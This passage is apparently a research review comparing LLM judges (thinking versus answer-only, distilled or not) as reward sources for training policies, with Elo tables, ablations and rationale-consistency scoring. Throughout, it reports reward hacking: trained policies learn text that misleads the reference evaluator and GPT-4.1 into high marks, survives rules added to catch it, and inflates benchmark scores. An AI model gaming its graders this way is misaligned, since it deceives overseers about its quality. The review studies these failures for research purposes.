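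This is the study's most direct evidence that a judge's reasoning length affects the policy it trains. Liu and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort is crucial for training stronger policies. However, the judges also differed in their training examples. For the shorter versions, the researchers kept only the examples on which the evaluator reached the same decision as it had at high effort. That left about 165,000 examples for the medium-effort judge but only 125,000 for the low-effort one. The examples missing from the low-effort set were probably the harder ones, since a sentence or two of reasoning had not been enough to get them right.

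Each judge also learned to reason at its own length. A cleaner test of judge compute would use one trained judge to train several policies, cutting its reasoning short at a different point for each. The experiment does not separate the effect of writing more reasoning from the effect of having been trained on more of the evaluator's reasoning.

### Judges that static agreement ranked wrongly

If agreement with the evaluator predicted which judge trains the best policy, the results below would run from good to bad. They don't.

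| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only 14B with rubrics | 89.7 | Hacking |
| Thinking 8B, high effort | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Answer-only 14B | 87.8 | Hacking |
| Thinking 8B, medium effort | 86.0 | Improved, but less than at high effort |
| Thinking 8B, no distillation | 86.0 | Hacking |
| Thinking 4B, high effort | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Thinking 4B, no distillation | 85.1 | Hacking |
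| Thinking 8B, low effort | 79.9 | Severe hacking |

A developer choosing by static agreement would have picked the judge in the first row. For that judge, Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for every prompt. The evaluator used the prompt and the general marking rules to list what a good response should contain. For the retirement speech, a rubric might include a specific memory of the colleague and a length suited to the occasion. The 14-billion-parameter judge received these rubrics both during its training and when it scored the policy's responses.

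On the fixed test, rubrics raised the untrained judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. They added 1.9 points for the trained judge, making it the most accurate in the table. Policies trained with that judge hacked the reward in much the same way as those trained without rubrics. But reference scores kept rising for policies trained with a thinking judge that had less than a third as many parameters and agreement almost four points lower.

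The judges trained without distillation are even more informative, because they have the same sizes and original models as the distilled judges and also reason before giving a mark. Liu and colleagues skipped the stage in which a judge imitates the evaluator's reasoning and trained these Qwen3 models only by GRPO on the evaluator's verdicts. At 4 billion parameters, leaving out distillation lowered static agreement by just 0.8 points, from 85.9 to 85.1, yet policies trained with the undistilled judge hacked the reward, while those trained with the distilled judge had rising reference scores.

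At 8 billion parameters, the judge without distillation and the medium-effort judge have the same agreement, 85.99, but the medium-effort judge trained better policies. The match to two decimal places could be a coincidence or a copying error. The comparison at 4 billion parameters doesn't depend on these figures.

By the reference evaluator's scores, the benefit came from the judge having learned to reason the way the evaluator does, and the extra judge compute was a byproduct of that reasoning. A judge that developed its own way of reasoning did no better than one that gave only an answer.

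### Comparing responses in pairs

Liu and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment with pairwise judges. The judges had 8 billion parameters and the policy was the Llama model. On a fixed test of which response the evaluator preferred, the results were:

| Judge | Answer-only (%) | Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.8 | 85.0 |
| Trained on the evaluator's labels | 90.0 | 94.8 |

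These figures are ordinary accuracy, so they can't be compared with the agreement scores above.

Each response is rewarded by its win rate against the others in its group. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the group's average win rate is always one half, however good the responses are. To track progress, Liu and colleagues had the judges compare the policy's responses with GPT-4o's.

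The outcome matched the pointwise experiment. The policy trained against the thinking judge scored highly with the reference evaluator, and the policy trained against the answer-only judge hacked the reward, even though using comparisons meant many more judgements per group.

### What the high scores were for

Two of these policies also scored well with another judge, GPT-4.1, when Liu and colleagues tested them on Arena-Hard-V2. This newer version of the benchmark used in *Reward Reasoning Model* contains 250 creative writing requests and 500 hard prompts, including software engineering and maths problems. GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for the hard prompts. A score of 50 means a draw with the baseline. The scores below include the benchmark's statistical correction for style.

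| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 8B, trained against the pairwise 8B thinking judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 8B, trained against the pointwise 4B thinking judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 72.5 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

Taken at face value, the scores suggest that training against a small judge made an 8-billion-parameter Llama nearly equal to o3 and far better than a Llama model almost nine times its size. GPT-4.1 gave the trained model a higher win rate than it gave GPT-4.1's own answers. Without the correction for style, the pairwise-trained policy ranked first among all 30 models on both parts of the benchmark, with scores of 99.2 and 97.2.

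The policies achieved this by learning to produce text that misled the reference evaluator into giving high marks. The same kind of text also misled GPT-4.1.

When Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found the same strategy in all of them. The evaluator's instructions already called for very poor marks for any response designed to win a high score. The researchers then rewrote those instructions in several ways, including by adding rules aimed at this behaviour, but the evaluator still failed to detect it.

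This changes the meaning of the earlier results. "Kept rising" in the table of judges means that gpt-oss-120b gave the policies higher and higher marks. For at least the Llama policy, most of the late rise presumably came from fooling this evaluator more often. The policies trained against answer-only judges also hacked the reward, but in a way that the evaluator could detect.

Deception's role in the other results is less clear. On Arena-Hard, the policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored lower than the Llama policy, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the starting models. The slow improvement during the first several hundred steps, before the jump, may include real gains in quality. The policies trained with the medium-effort judge may write better than those trained with the low-effort judge, or may only be better at misleading the evaluator.

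On the hard prompts, the pairwise-trained policy scored 47 points higher than the pointwise-trained one. This may be because Arena-Hard's judge compares two answers, as the pairwise policy's training judge did. A policy that learns to mislead one format of judging would probably do best on a benchmark with the same format. This is only a guess, because the two training judges also differed in size.

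### A better signal or a closer copy

Liu and colleagues are fairly hopeful about distillation. They argue that the evaluator's reasoning gives the training judge more detailed supervision than a final score does, which may be critical for training good judges. On this view, the thinking judge learned more about what makes a response good.

The same results could also mean that the thinking judge imitated the evaluator's reasoning closely enough to reproduce more of its mistakes. A policy that exploits those mistakes to score well with the judge would then score well with the evaluator too.

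A little algebra shows why the reference scores can't separate these readings. Let $q$ be the real quality of a response, and let $e_T$ and $e_R$ be the errors of the training judge and the reference evaluator. The training judge gives $q + e_T$ and the evaluator gives $q + e_R$. The experiment detects reward hacking by the gap between them:

$$(q + e_T) - (q + e_R) = e_T - e_R$$

Real quality cancels out, and so does any error that the two judges share. Suppose a retirement speech deserves a 4. These made-up scores show what the experiment would record:

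| Training judge | Its score | Evaluator's score | Gap | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its own mistakes | 9 | 3 | 6 | Reward hacking |
| Shares the evaluator's mistakes | 9 | 9 | 0 | A strong policy |

Both judges overrate the speech by 5 points. The second one looks much better only because the evaluator overrates the speech as well.

Several of the ablations are easier to explain if the thinking judge is a copy of the evaluator. If reasoning alone made a judge harder to exploit, the judges trained without distillation should have shown some benefit, but their policies hacked the reward much as the answer-only judges' policies did. The rubrics also came from the evaluator and made the judge more accurate. But they list what a good response should contain, and the evaluator wrote them without seeing any response, so they would convey its standards but little about how it reacts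 to misleading text. The effort experiment fits both explanations, because a judge that imitates 982 tokens of reasoning instead of 43 has more reasoning to work with and has also learned far more about how the evaluator judges.

Other work shows that preferences can pass from model to model in this way. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied judges rating models that had been trained on text from a model related to the judge. When the model that wrote the text had inherited the judge's preferences, the judge's bias towards the resulting student averaged 19.3% on the study's measure. The average was 8.9% when judge and writer only belonged to the same series of models, and 2.8% when they came from different series. The comparison with the Meta and Yale experiment isn't exact, because there the evaluator's preferences would have to pass through rewards in the last step instead of text. But in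 both cases the preferences would reach the rated model through an intermediate model, which in the Meta and Yale experiment is the training judge.

The result from Raychev and colleagues is similar. Their answer-only judges usually trained the better policies, and their reference evaluator was also an answer-only judge. In each experiment, the kind of training judge that resembled the reference evaluator did better.

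The success against GPT-4.1 complicates the idea of a simple copy, because GPT-4.1 had no part in training the judges, used a different prompt and compared pairs of answers. The policies must have found a weakness that isn't unique to gpt-oss-120b. But both models come from OpenAI and may have more in common than two unrelated models would. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Arena-Hard's other standard judge, Google's Gemini 2.5, because its results are more stable and easier to reproduce. That is a sensible reason, but a run with Gemini would have been better evidence of how general the weakness is. If it is general, adding more language models as judges would offer little protection. Liu and colleagues recommend several measures for future judges, including training on adversarial outputs, updated prompts and rubrics, and panels of different judges.

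A thinking judge can apparently also do well without distilled reasoning. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, in *RLLM*, trained a Qwen3 judge with 32 billion parameters by GRPO on a stronger model's verdicts, with no reasoning to imitate, and used it to train a policy with 1.7 billion. They compared this policy with one trained against a scalar reward model:

| Test | Scalar reward model | Thinking judge |
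|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 47.2 | 49.2 |
| Arena-Hard-V2, hard prompts | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Arena-Hard-V2, creative writing | 8.5 | 14.7 |

Two differences may explain why this worked when the judges without distillation at Meta and Yale failed. The judge was about 19 times the size of the policy, whereas Liu and colleagues used judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters for policies of 4 to 8 billion. It had also learned from responses written by the policy it would later train. Whitehouse and colleagues found that both a large size gap and this kind of practice mattered. The advantage over the scalar model could also come from size, since that model had only 8 billion parameters. Language models graded all of these tests, so the gains are open to the same doubt as any other Arena-Hard score. The scores are at least modest, without the sudden jump to 90 that exposed the Llama policy.

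The Meta and Yale study did not collect human ratings to compare the policies trained against thinking judges with those trained against answer-only judges, or with the models they started from. The nearest thing to a human evaluation is the researchers' own reading of those 100 or so outputs. Blind ratings of outputs from before and after the jump at 700 to 1,000 steps would show whether the early gains were real. A second useful experiment would distil one model's reasoning into the training judge and evaluate the policy with an unrelated model. If distilled reasoning is a better signal, the unrelated evaluator should also prefer the resulting policy, but if the training judge is mainly a copy of the first model, much of the advantage should disappear.

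## The creative-writing experiment: answer-only judges against thinking judges

Raychev and colleagues compared answer-only and thinking judges on short stories. In seven of eight matched settings, training with the answer-only judge produced the policy that their reference evaluator rated higher. Yet at every size, the thinking judges had been more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, so a developer who chose a judge by static accuracy would usually have picked the worse source of rewards. Liu and colleagues found nearly the reverse.

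### From Reddit votes to rewards

The preferences in this experiment came from Reddit votes, in the LitBench pairs that Fein and colleagues compiled, and passed through two models before reaching a policy. Nobody rated stories specifically for the experiment.

The reference evaluator was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 21,000 pairs of stories to pick the one with more votes. On 1,000 pairs outside its training set, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. It gives its verdict without reasoning, which limited the compute needed for the later comparisons. It then relabelled about 22,000 further pairs, and the training judges learned from those labels. These judges were also Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and each size had an answer-only and a thinking version.

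The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each was trained with online DPO for about 460 steps. At each step, it wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts.

The answer-only judges learned by imitating the reference evaluator's verdicts. The thinking judges learned by GRPO. For each pair, the judge wrote eight chains of reasoning, and each chain earned a point if it ended in the reference evaluator's verdict. A judge could earn a second point by getting the pair right in both orders, but this bonus had almost no effect because it went to every correct chain in a group at once. For example, rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0 became 0, 2, 2 and 0, and GRPO's normalisation turns both sets into advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1.

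On the fixed test, GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge's agreement with the reference evaluator from 60.0% to 83.2%. Two other ways of teaching the same model to reason did much worse. Training it on its own successful reasoning, a method called STaR, gave 60.7%, and training it to imitate the reasoning of an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave 64.7%. The weak result from imitation may help explain why reasoning lowered accuracy on LitBench, where the thinking judge had learned by copying GPT-4.1's explanations. Taking a majority over 5 or 16 verdicts added a little more accuracy, but Raychev and colleagues decided it wasn't worth the compute during policy training.

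### The gaps in Elo

Every ten steps, the researchers saved a sample of each policy's stories. The reference evaluator compared these snapshots in pairs, and the results became Elo ratings. If snapshots $i$ and $j$ have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the chance that the evaluator prefers a story from $i$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

Equal ratings mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 200 means 76%. Only differences between ratings in the same set are meaningful, so a policy with 800 points in one set isn't necessarily worse than a policy with 1,400 in another.

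The table shows the answer-only policy's lead over the thinking judge's policy, first at each policy's highest-rated snapshot and then averaged over its five best. A negative number means the thinking judge's policy did better.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead at peak (95% interval) | Lead over best five (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 (−59 to 25) |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 94 (48 to 134) |
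| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 24 (−2 to 65) |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 159 (133 to 214) |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 141 (93 to 189) |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 25 (−18 to 88) |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 193 (134 to 257) |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 243 (189 to 343) |

The average lead at peak is 126 points, so the reference evaluator would prefer the answer-only policy's story about 67% of the time. Five of the eight intervals are entirely above zero.

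The intervals are too narrow for a claim about judges in general. Raychev and colleagues computed them by resampling the recorded comparisons 200 times, which shows how much the ratings depend on those particular matches. But they trained each policy only once, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs. Half of the rows involve 4-billion-parameter judges. If the thinking judge of that size happened to turn out badly, it would have affected four results at once, so seven wins out of eight is weaker evidence than seven separate experiments would be.

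Peak ratings, however, make the thinking judges look better than final ratings do. Policies trained with thinking judges lost an average of 130 points between the peak and the final snapshot, while those trained with answer-only judges lost 60. The answer-only policies' average lead had therefore grown to nearly 200 points by the end of training, and that is the gap that matters to a developer who keeps the final version.

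One of these declines looks like reward hacking. In a separate set of ratings, the reference evaluator's score for the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the thinking judge of the same size peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 502 by step 460. Over the same period, the training judge's score for the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972. These ratings imply that the training judge would prefer the later stories 72% of the time, while the reference evaluator would prefer the earlier ones 85% of the time.

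Single snapshots are noisy, though. Between steps 450 and 460, that policy dropped from 577 to 502, while a policy trained by an untrained thinking judge jumped from 414 to 542. These swings are about as large as the average gap between the two kinds of judge. The averages over five snapshots are more reliable, and they show the same seven wins, with a mean lead of 107 points.

### A more accurate judge that trained a worse policy

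Raychev and colleagues also saved the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge at seven points in its own training and used each version to train a policy.

| Judge's GRPO steps | Static accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59.7 |
| 50 | 61.5 |
| 100 | 64.5 |
| 150 | 68.7 |
| 200 | 71.5 |
| 250 | 79.2 |
| 300 | 82.3 |

The judge from step 250 trained a better policy than the judge from step 300. This comparison is cleaner than the one between thinking and answer-only judges, because both versions have the same size, format and training method. They differ only in 50 steps of training, which raised the judge's accuracy by 3.1 points but made its rewards worse.

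It is hard to tell how much worse. The surviving record is a plot of smoothed curves without ratings for the individual judges, and each judge trained only one policy, on 40,000 prompts, less than half as many as in the main runs. Given the swings described above, a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

An older result makes this more believable. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) saved small reward models at many points in their training and used them to train T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies, whether the goal was relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. However, the three models that graded these policies were right only 70% to 78% of the time, about as often as the best reward models, so the measurements were hardly more reliable than the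 rewards.

Extra training may hurt because GRPO rewards only the judge's verdict, not the steps that lead to it. Late in training, a judge may learn lines of reasoning that happen to produce the right label on Reddit stories but fail once the policy's stories look different. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

They also work out what a wrong verdict does to a DPO update, which shows how a judge with fewer mistakes can still do more damage. Let $\Delta$ be the bracket in the DPO loss, the policy's movement towards the better story minus its movement towards the worse one. With the right label the loss is $\ell_+ = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and with the labels swapped it is $\ell_- = -\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. Their gradients are

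$$\nabla\ell_+ = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\nabla\Delta, \qquad \nabla\ell_- = \beta\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\,\nabla\Delta$$

Since $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ and $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ add up to 1, the difference between them is simply

$$\nabla\ell_- - \nabla\ell_+ = \beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

So the harm from a mistake depends on $\nabla\Delta$, the direction in which preferring one story over the other moves the policy. If the stories are nearly identical, their effects almost cancel and a wrong verdict does little harm. If one is restrained and the other gushing, a verdict that wrongly favours the gushing one pushes the policy towards gushing. Static accuracy counts both mistakes equally, and it is measured on stories by Reddit users, while the policy learns from pairs of its own stories.

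### Judge size and policy size

Making the judge larger helped much more reliably than making it think. These are the six best combinations, all in one set of ratings:

| Judge | Policy size | Average of best five | Peak | Step of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only 4B | 8B | 1,645 | 1,736 | 450 |
| Answer-only 14B | 4B | 1,630 | 1,719 | 430 |
| Answer-only 8B | 4B | 1,513 | 1,549 | 460 |
| Thinking 8B | 4B | 1,488 | 1,507 | 460 |
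| Answer-only 4B | 4B | 1,467 | 1,488 | 420 |
| Thinking 14B | 4B | 1,437 | 1,451 | 440 |

For the 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4B answer-only judge with a 14B one raised the average of the best five snapshots by 163 points, while replacing it with a 4B thinking judge lowered that average by 141. The gains from size continued even when the judge was larger than the policy, so a judge the same size as its policy may be too small. Thinking judges also improved with size overall, but the 14B version did slightly worse than the 8B one, and worse than an answer-only judge with less than a third of its parameters.

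Raychev and colleagues fitted a simple formula to all 16 runs. For answer-only judges, doubling the policy's size is associated with a gain of 176 points, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. For thinking judges, the figures are 119 and 116. The formula has six coefficients for 16 data points, and the runs never vary both sizes together, so it describes these runs but is a poor guide to sizes outside their range. It overstates some gains even within that range. For example, doubling an answer-only judge from 4B to 8B added 46 points, compared with the formula's 136.

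The better way to split parameters between the policy and the judge also depends on the kind of judge. With 12 billion parameters in total, the answer-only pipeline did better with an 8B policy and a 4B judge than with the sizes swapped (1,645 against 1,513), while the thinking pipeline did better with a 4B policy and an 8B judge (1,488 against 1,402).

The reason seems to be that larger policies learned to exploit the thinking judge sooner. With a 4B thinking judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. The 8B policy still reached the highest peak of the four. This looks different from the result of Gao and colleagues, who found that a larger policy gained less from a fixed reward model but peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller one. But they measured distance,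 while these figures count training steps. A larger policy may cover the same distance in fewer steps, but the surviving distance records from the story experiment are too heavily processed to check this.

The answer-only runs may have been too short for reward hacking to appear. All four in the table above peaked between steps 420 and 460, close to the end of the recorded ratings. A test of the constant $\beta$ suggests the same. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the frozen reference model, which should lead to reward hacking if the judge has weaknesses the policy can find. With an answer-only judge, however, cutting $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from 357 to 1,122, so these policies still had room to improve. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, and by the end every one of their answer-only policies was hacking the reward. A step of GRPO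 isn't equivalent to a step of online DPO, but a longer story-writing run might also have ended in reward hacking.

### Reasoning or the way it was trained

The thinking judges and answer-only judges differ in how they were trained as well as in whether they reason. An answer-only judge trained on the correct verdicts for nearly 44,000 examples, counting each pair in both orders. A thinking judge had to find reasoning that led to the correct verdict by trial and error, and its only feedback was whether it had succeeded. At 16 prompts per step, the 300 steps in the table of judge versions cover only 4,800 examples. The experiment therefore compares two ways of training a judge, and it can't show that reasoning itself makes a judge a worse source of rewards.

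One comparison does come close to isolating reasoning. Qwen3-4B can judge in either mode before any further training, with exactly the same weights. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B policy with each mode, and then with the trained judges:

| 4B judge | Peak, answer-only | Peak, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 476 | 542 |
| Trained | 961 | 803 |

Before training, the thinking mode was ahead by 66 points. Training helped both judges, but it helped the answer-only judge almost twice as much. This suggests that the training recipe caused the reversal, although the initial lead was too small, given the noise, to show that the untrained thinking mode was really better.

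The Meta and Yale results fit this reading. Thinking judges trained by GRPO alone also led to reward hacking there, and only those that had first imitated the reference evaluator's reasoning produced policies with lasting high scores. All of the trained thinking judges in the story experiment learned by GRPO alone. They couldn't have imitated the reference evaluator's reasoning, because it gave answers without writing any. Both experiments therefore suggest that this kind of thinking judge is a poor source of rewards, at least when it is about as small as the policy. Whitehouse and colleagues had more success with a judge trained by GRPO alone, but it was far larger than its policy.

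### A reference evaluator that resembles one side

The reference evaluator is an answer-only Qwen3 model trained to imitate labels, as is every answer-only training judge. Any mistakes the evaluator shares with a judge could inflate the ratings, as in the Meta and Yale experiment.

Belonging to the same model family can't by itself explain the gap, since the thinking judges are also Qwen3 models and learned from the same labels. On Reddit stories, they even agreed with the reference evaluator more often than the answer-only judges did. If the evaluator is especially similar to the answer-only judges, the similarity must therefore appear mainly on stories written by the policies. Raychev and colleagues describe one way this could happen. On unfamiliar text, a fine-tuned judge may fall back on the original model's preferences, and two answer-only judges may fall back on the same ones. One could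 test this by comparing the reference evaluator with the model it was fine-tuned from, first on Reddit stories and then on early and late stories from a policy, to see whether their judgments become more similar. The researchers did not run this test.

*Preference Leakage* gives mixed evidence on how large such an effect might be. Its measure of bias was 23.6% when a student model had imitated text from the model that later judged it, but only 5.2% when the student had learned from that model's preferences by DPO, which suggests that DPO passes on less bias. But the bias was also greater for subjective tasks such as writing than for maths, so it could be larger for short stories, which are highly subjective.

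A thinking reference evaluator would be the obvious control. Raychev and colleagues used one in a side experiment on general instructions, but only with untrained judges, so that experiment provides no evidence about the reversal.

The researchers also had a different judge, Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family, compare stories from the best snapshots in two of the eight settings, on 40 prompts each. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons: 17 of 40 with the 4B judges and 25 of 40 with the 14B judges. The researchers call this inconclusive, which is fair on the question of which policy writes better stories. But the reference evaluator's leads of 135 and 269 Elo points imply that the answer-only policies should win about 69% and 82% of the time, or 60 of the 80 comparisons, and even the lower ends of the two intervals imply about 50. The second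 judge saw each pair in only one order, and careless judging would pull any result towards 40. Still, its verdicts do not support a lead as large as the reference evaluator reported, and the leads in the other six settings have had no outside check.

The 79% agreement with Reddit votes does not help much either, because people wrote all of those stories. The scalar reward model that Fein and colleagues trained on LitBench agreed with readers much less often when language models wrote the stories.

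### The same opening line

The stories themselves are another reason for caution. With a 4B policy and 4B judges, 94% of the stories from the best snapshot of the policy trained with the answer-only judge began with the same line. These stories also repeated lines more often than those from the policy trained with the thinking judge, though the style became more uniform under both judges.

Neither the training judge nor the reference evaluator could have detected this repetition, because each comparison covers only two stories for one prompt. A stock opening isn't penalized as long as it sounds good once, though someone reading ten stories in a row would notice it immediately. The Elo lead in this setting therefore means, at most, that the evaluator rated individual stories higher, not that the policy had become a better writer in a sense that readers or publishers would care about.

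It may mean less than that, because an opening that suits nearly every prompt isn't tailored to any of them. A policy would learn to use one if the judge rewarded it regardless of the story that followed. In this same setting, the second judge preferred the answer-only stories in just 17 of 40 comparisons. The rating no longer seems to track the quality of the writing here, though that isn't proof of reward hacking.

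### What human readers preferred

In a similar experiment, a team at Alibaba (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026, *Rewarding Creativity*) trained a 72-billion-parameter story-writing policy with a thinking judge and a second policy in the same way with a scalar reward model. Human readers preferred the thinking judge's policy 62.7% of the time. The team started from more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared. It first trained the thinking judge to imitate about 1,400 examples of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, keeping only cases in which Gemini had agreed with the screenwriters whichever story came first. GRPO then raised the judge's accuracy on 500 new expert-labelled pairs from 63.1% to 68.3%.

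This result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either. The scalar reward model was only 54.1% accurate, barely above chance, so almost any competent judge should have beaten it. In the Qwen3 story experiment, the answer-only judges were good and only slightly less accurate than the thinking judges. Li and colleagues do show that a thinking judge can improve fiction as rated by human readers, at least when the judge learns from expert preferences and imitates some carefully filtered reasoning before GRPO begins. Human readers have not yet evaluated the answer-only and thinking policies from the Qwen3 experiment.

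## Judges trained to give the right verdict for the right reasons

Raychev and colleagues suspected that rewarding only the verdict had taught their thinking judge unreliable reasoning. Several teams have tried rewarding a judge's reasons as well. The two main experiments, both from Alibaba, compared a judge that learned to give people's reasons with one that learned from verdicts alone. In both, other language models rated the policy trained with the first judge as better. In a later comparison, a different team found almost no difference.

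### Right verdicts with bad reasons

A pairwise verdict has only two possible values, so even a guess is right half the time. Suppose a judge in training judges the same pair of speeches eight times. Twice, it reasons soundly and picks the right speech. The other six times it guesses, and three of the guesses are right. GRPO gives each of the five right verdicts an advantage of +0.77, so it reinforces the lucky guesses as strongly as the sound reasoning. On a maths problem, a guess would almost never be right, so only the two sound attempts would earn the reward, and each would get an advantage of +1.73.

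In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges are right for bad reasons. They used HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people compare two responses and explain their preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared each judge's critique with the human one. Among right verdicts, the critique was flawed 26.1% of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro itself was the judge, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. On the maths problems in MATH-500, they describe the rate of right answers with invalid working as "extremely low" for every model.

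The contrast is real, but these figures probably overstate it. A maths solution is either valid or not, whereas a critique counted as flawed if it differed too much from what the annotators wrote. A judge that gave a good reason no annotator mentioned would count as wrong, so the rates include some legitimate disagreement.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with a person's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, turned this comparison into a score called *rationale consistency*. They took 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs and had GPT-5 split the human comments on each pair into between three and seven separate points, leaving out vague praise and repetition. The judge lists five reasons along with its verdict. Another language model then compares the lists and gives each match a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the judge's reason $j$ fully covers human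 reason $i$. With $n$ human reasons, the score for the pair is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

Here $\pi$ is a pairing of the two lists that uses each reason at most once, so a judge cannot match several human reasons with one broad remark. Rationale consistency is the average over all pairs.

In one example, a user wanted adverts for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and the message that playing in advance relieves stress. Response A offered four adverts with hashtags, and response B offered three short ones under a heading that promised fewer than 100 characters. The human verdict was B, and so was the verdict of two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. Their reasons were very different:

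| Human reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Found | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit adverts | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over the character limit | Found | Missed |
| B leaves out playing in advance | Found | Missed |
| Rationale consistency | 75% | 0% |

Instead, o3-mini credited B for its emoji, clear labels and heading about the limit. Response A's first advert breaks the limit, at 119 characters with its hashtags, but o3-mini's reasoning doesn't involve the adverts' length. A policy trained against such a judge could earn the same credit by writing the heading and ignoring the limit. Static accuracy would count both judges as correct here.

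The best of 19 models had a rationale consistency of only about 40%. o3-mini scored almost half as high as o3, although their accuracy was similar. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that hides its real aims. Their results show only that right verdicts can come with poor reasons.

### Rewarding the reasons

Both Alibaba teams trained judges with GRPO and added the human reasons to the reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply a score for the verdict by a score for the reasons:

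$$R = v \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k\,m_k$$

The verdict score $v$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For the judge's $k$-th reason, $m_k$ is 1 if it matches a human reason and 0 if not, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge's first, third and fourth reasons match. If its verdict is also right, its reward is $(1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4 = 0.60$. If the matches came third, fourth and fifth, the reward would be only 0.36, so the reward is higher when the important reasons come first. When the team rewarded the reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted them.

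Wang, Wang and colleagues instead add a bonus. A wrong verdict earns 0, a right one earns 1, and a right one whose main arguments mostly match the human ones earns up to 1 more. For the eight attempts at the pair of speeches, the advantages would be as follows, if the sound attempts match the human reasons fully and the guesses don't match at all:

| Attempt | Verdict only | Full bonus for reasons | Verdict times reasons |
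|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasons, right verdict | +0.77 | +1.44 | +1.73 |
| Guess, right verdict | +0.77 | +0.16 | −0.58 |
| Guess, wrong verdict | −1.29 | −1.12 | −0.58 |

The bonus still slightly encourages lucky guesses, while multiplication treats them exactly like wrong answers.

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured rationale consistency before and after training, on HelpSteer3 and on 207 pairs of creative writing with reasons from other annotators:

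| Judge | HelpSteer3 (%) | Creative writing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| Trained on verdicts alone | 21.1 | 16.8 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 37.2 | 25.3 |

The two training runs earned almost the same reward for their verdicts, so the usual training record would not have revealed the difference in the judge's reasons. After verdict-only training, 62% of those reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other, up from 18%. With the combined reward, almost none did. On creative writing, however, the combined reward mostly prevented a decline, leaving the judge only 1.4 points above where it started. The large improvement was limited to the kind of data the judge had trained on.

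Other teams have seen the same decline, though not in every model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that verdict-only training raised a judge's accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% while its correctness on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured in *R-Align* how often a right verdict came with reasons that didn't match a reference. On HelpSteer3, verdict-only training raised this rate from 40.0% to 46.9% for a 14-billion-parameter judge but lowered it from 45.8% to 44.6% for an 8-billion-parameter judge.

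Rewarding reasons also improved the verdicts. On JudgeBench, the larger of the two judges that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained scored 82.0% with the combined reward and 75.7% without it. Wang, Wang and colleagues report a smaller gain for their 7-billion-parameter judge. Its scores on seven benchmarks average 63.4% (the paper gives 64.8%, but this doesn't match the individual scores), compared with 61.6% for verdict-only training.

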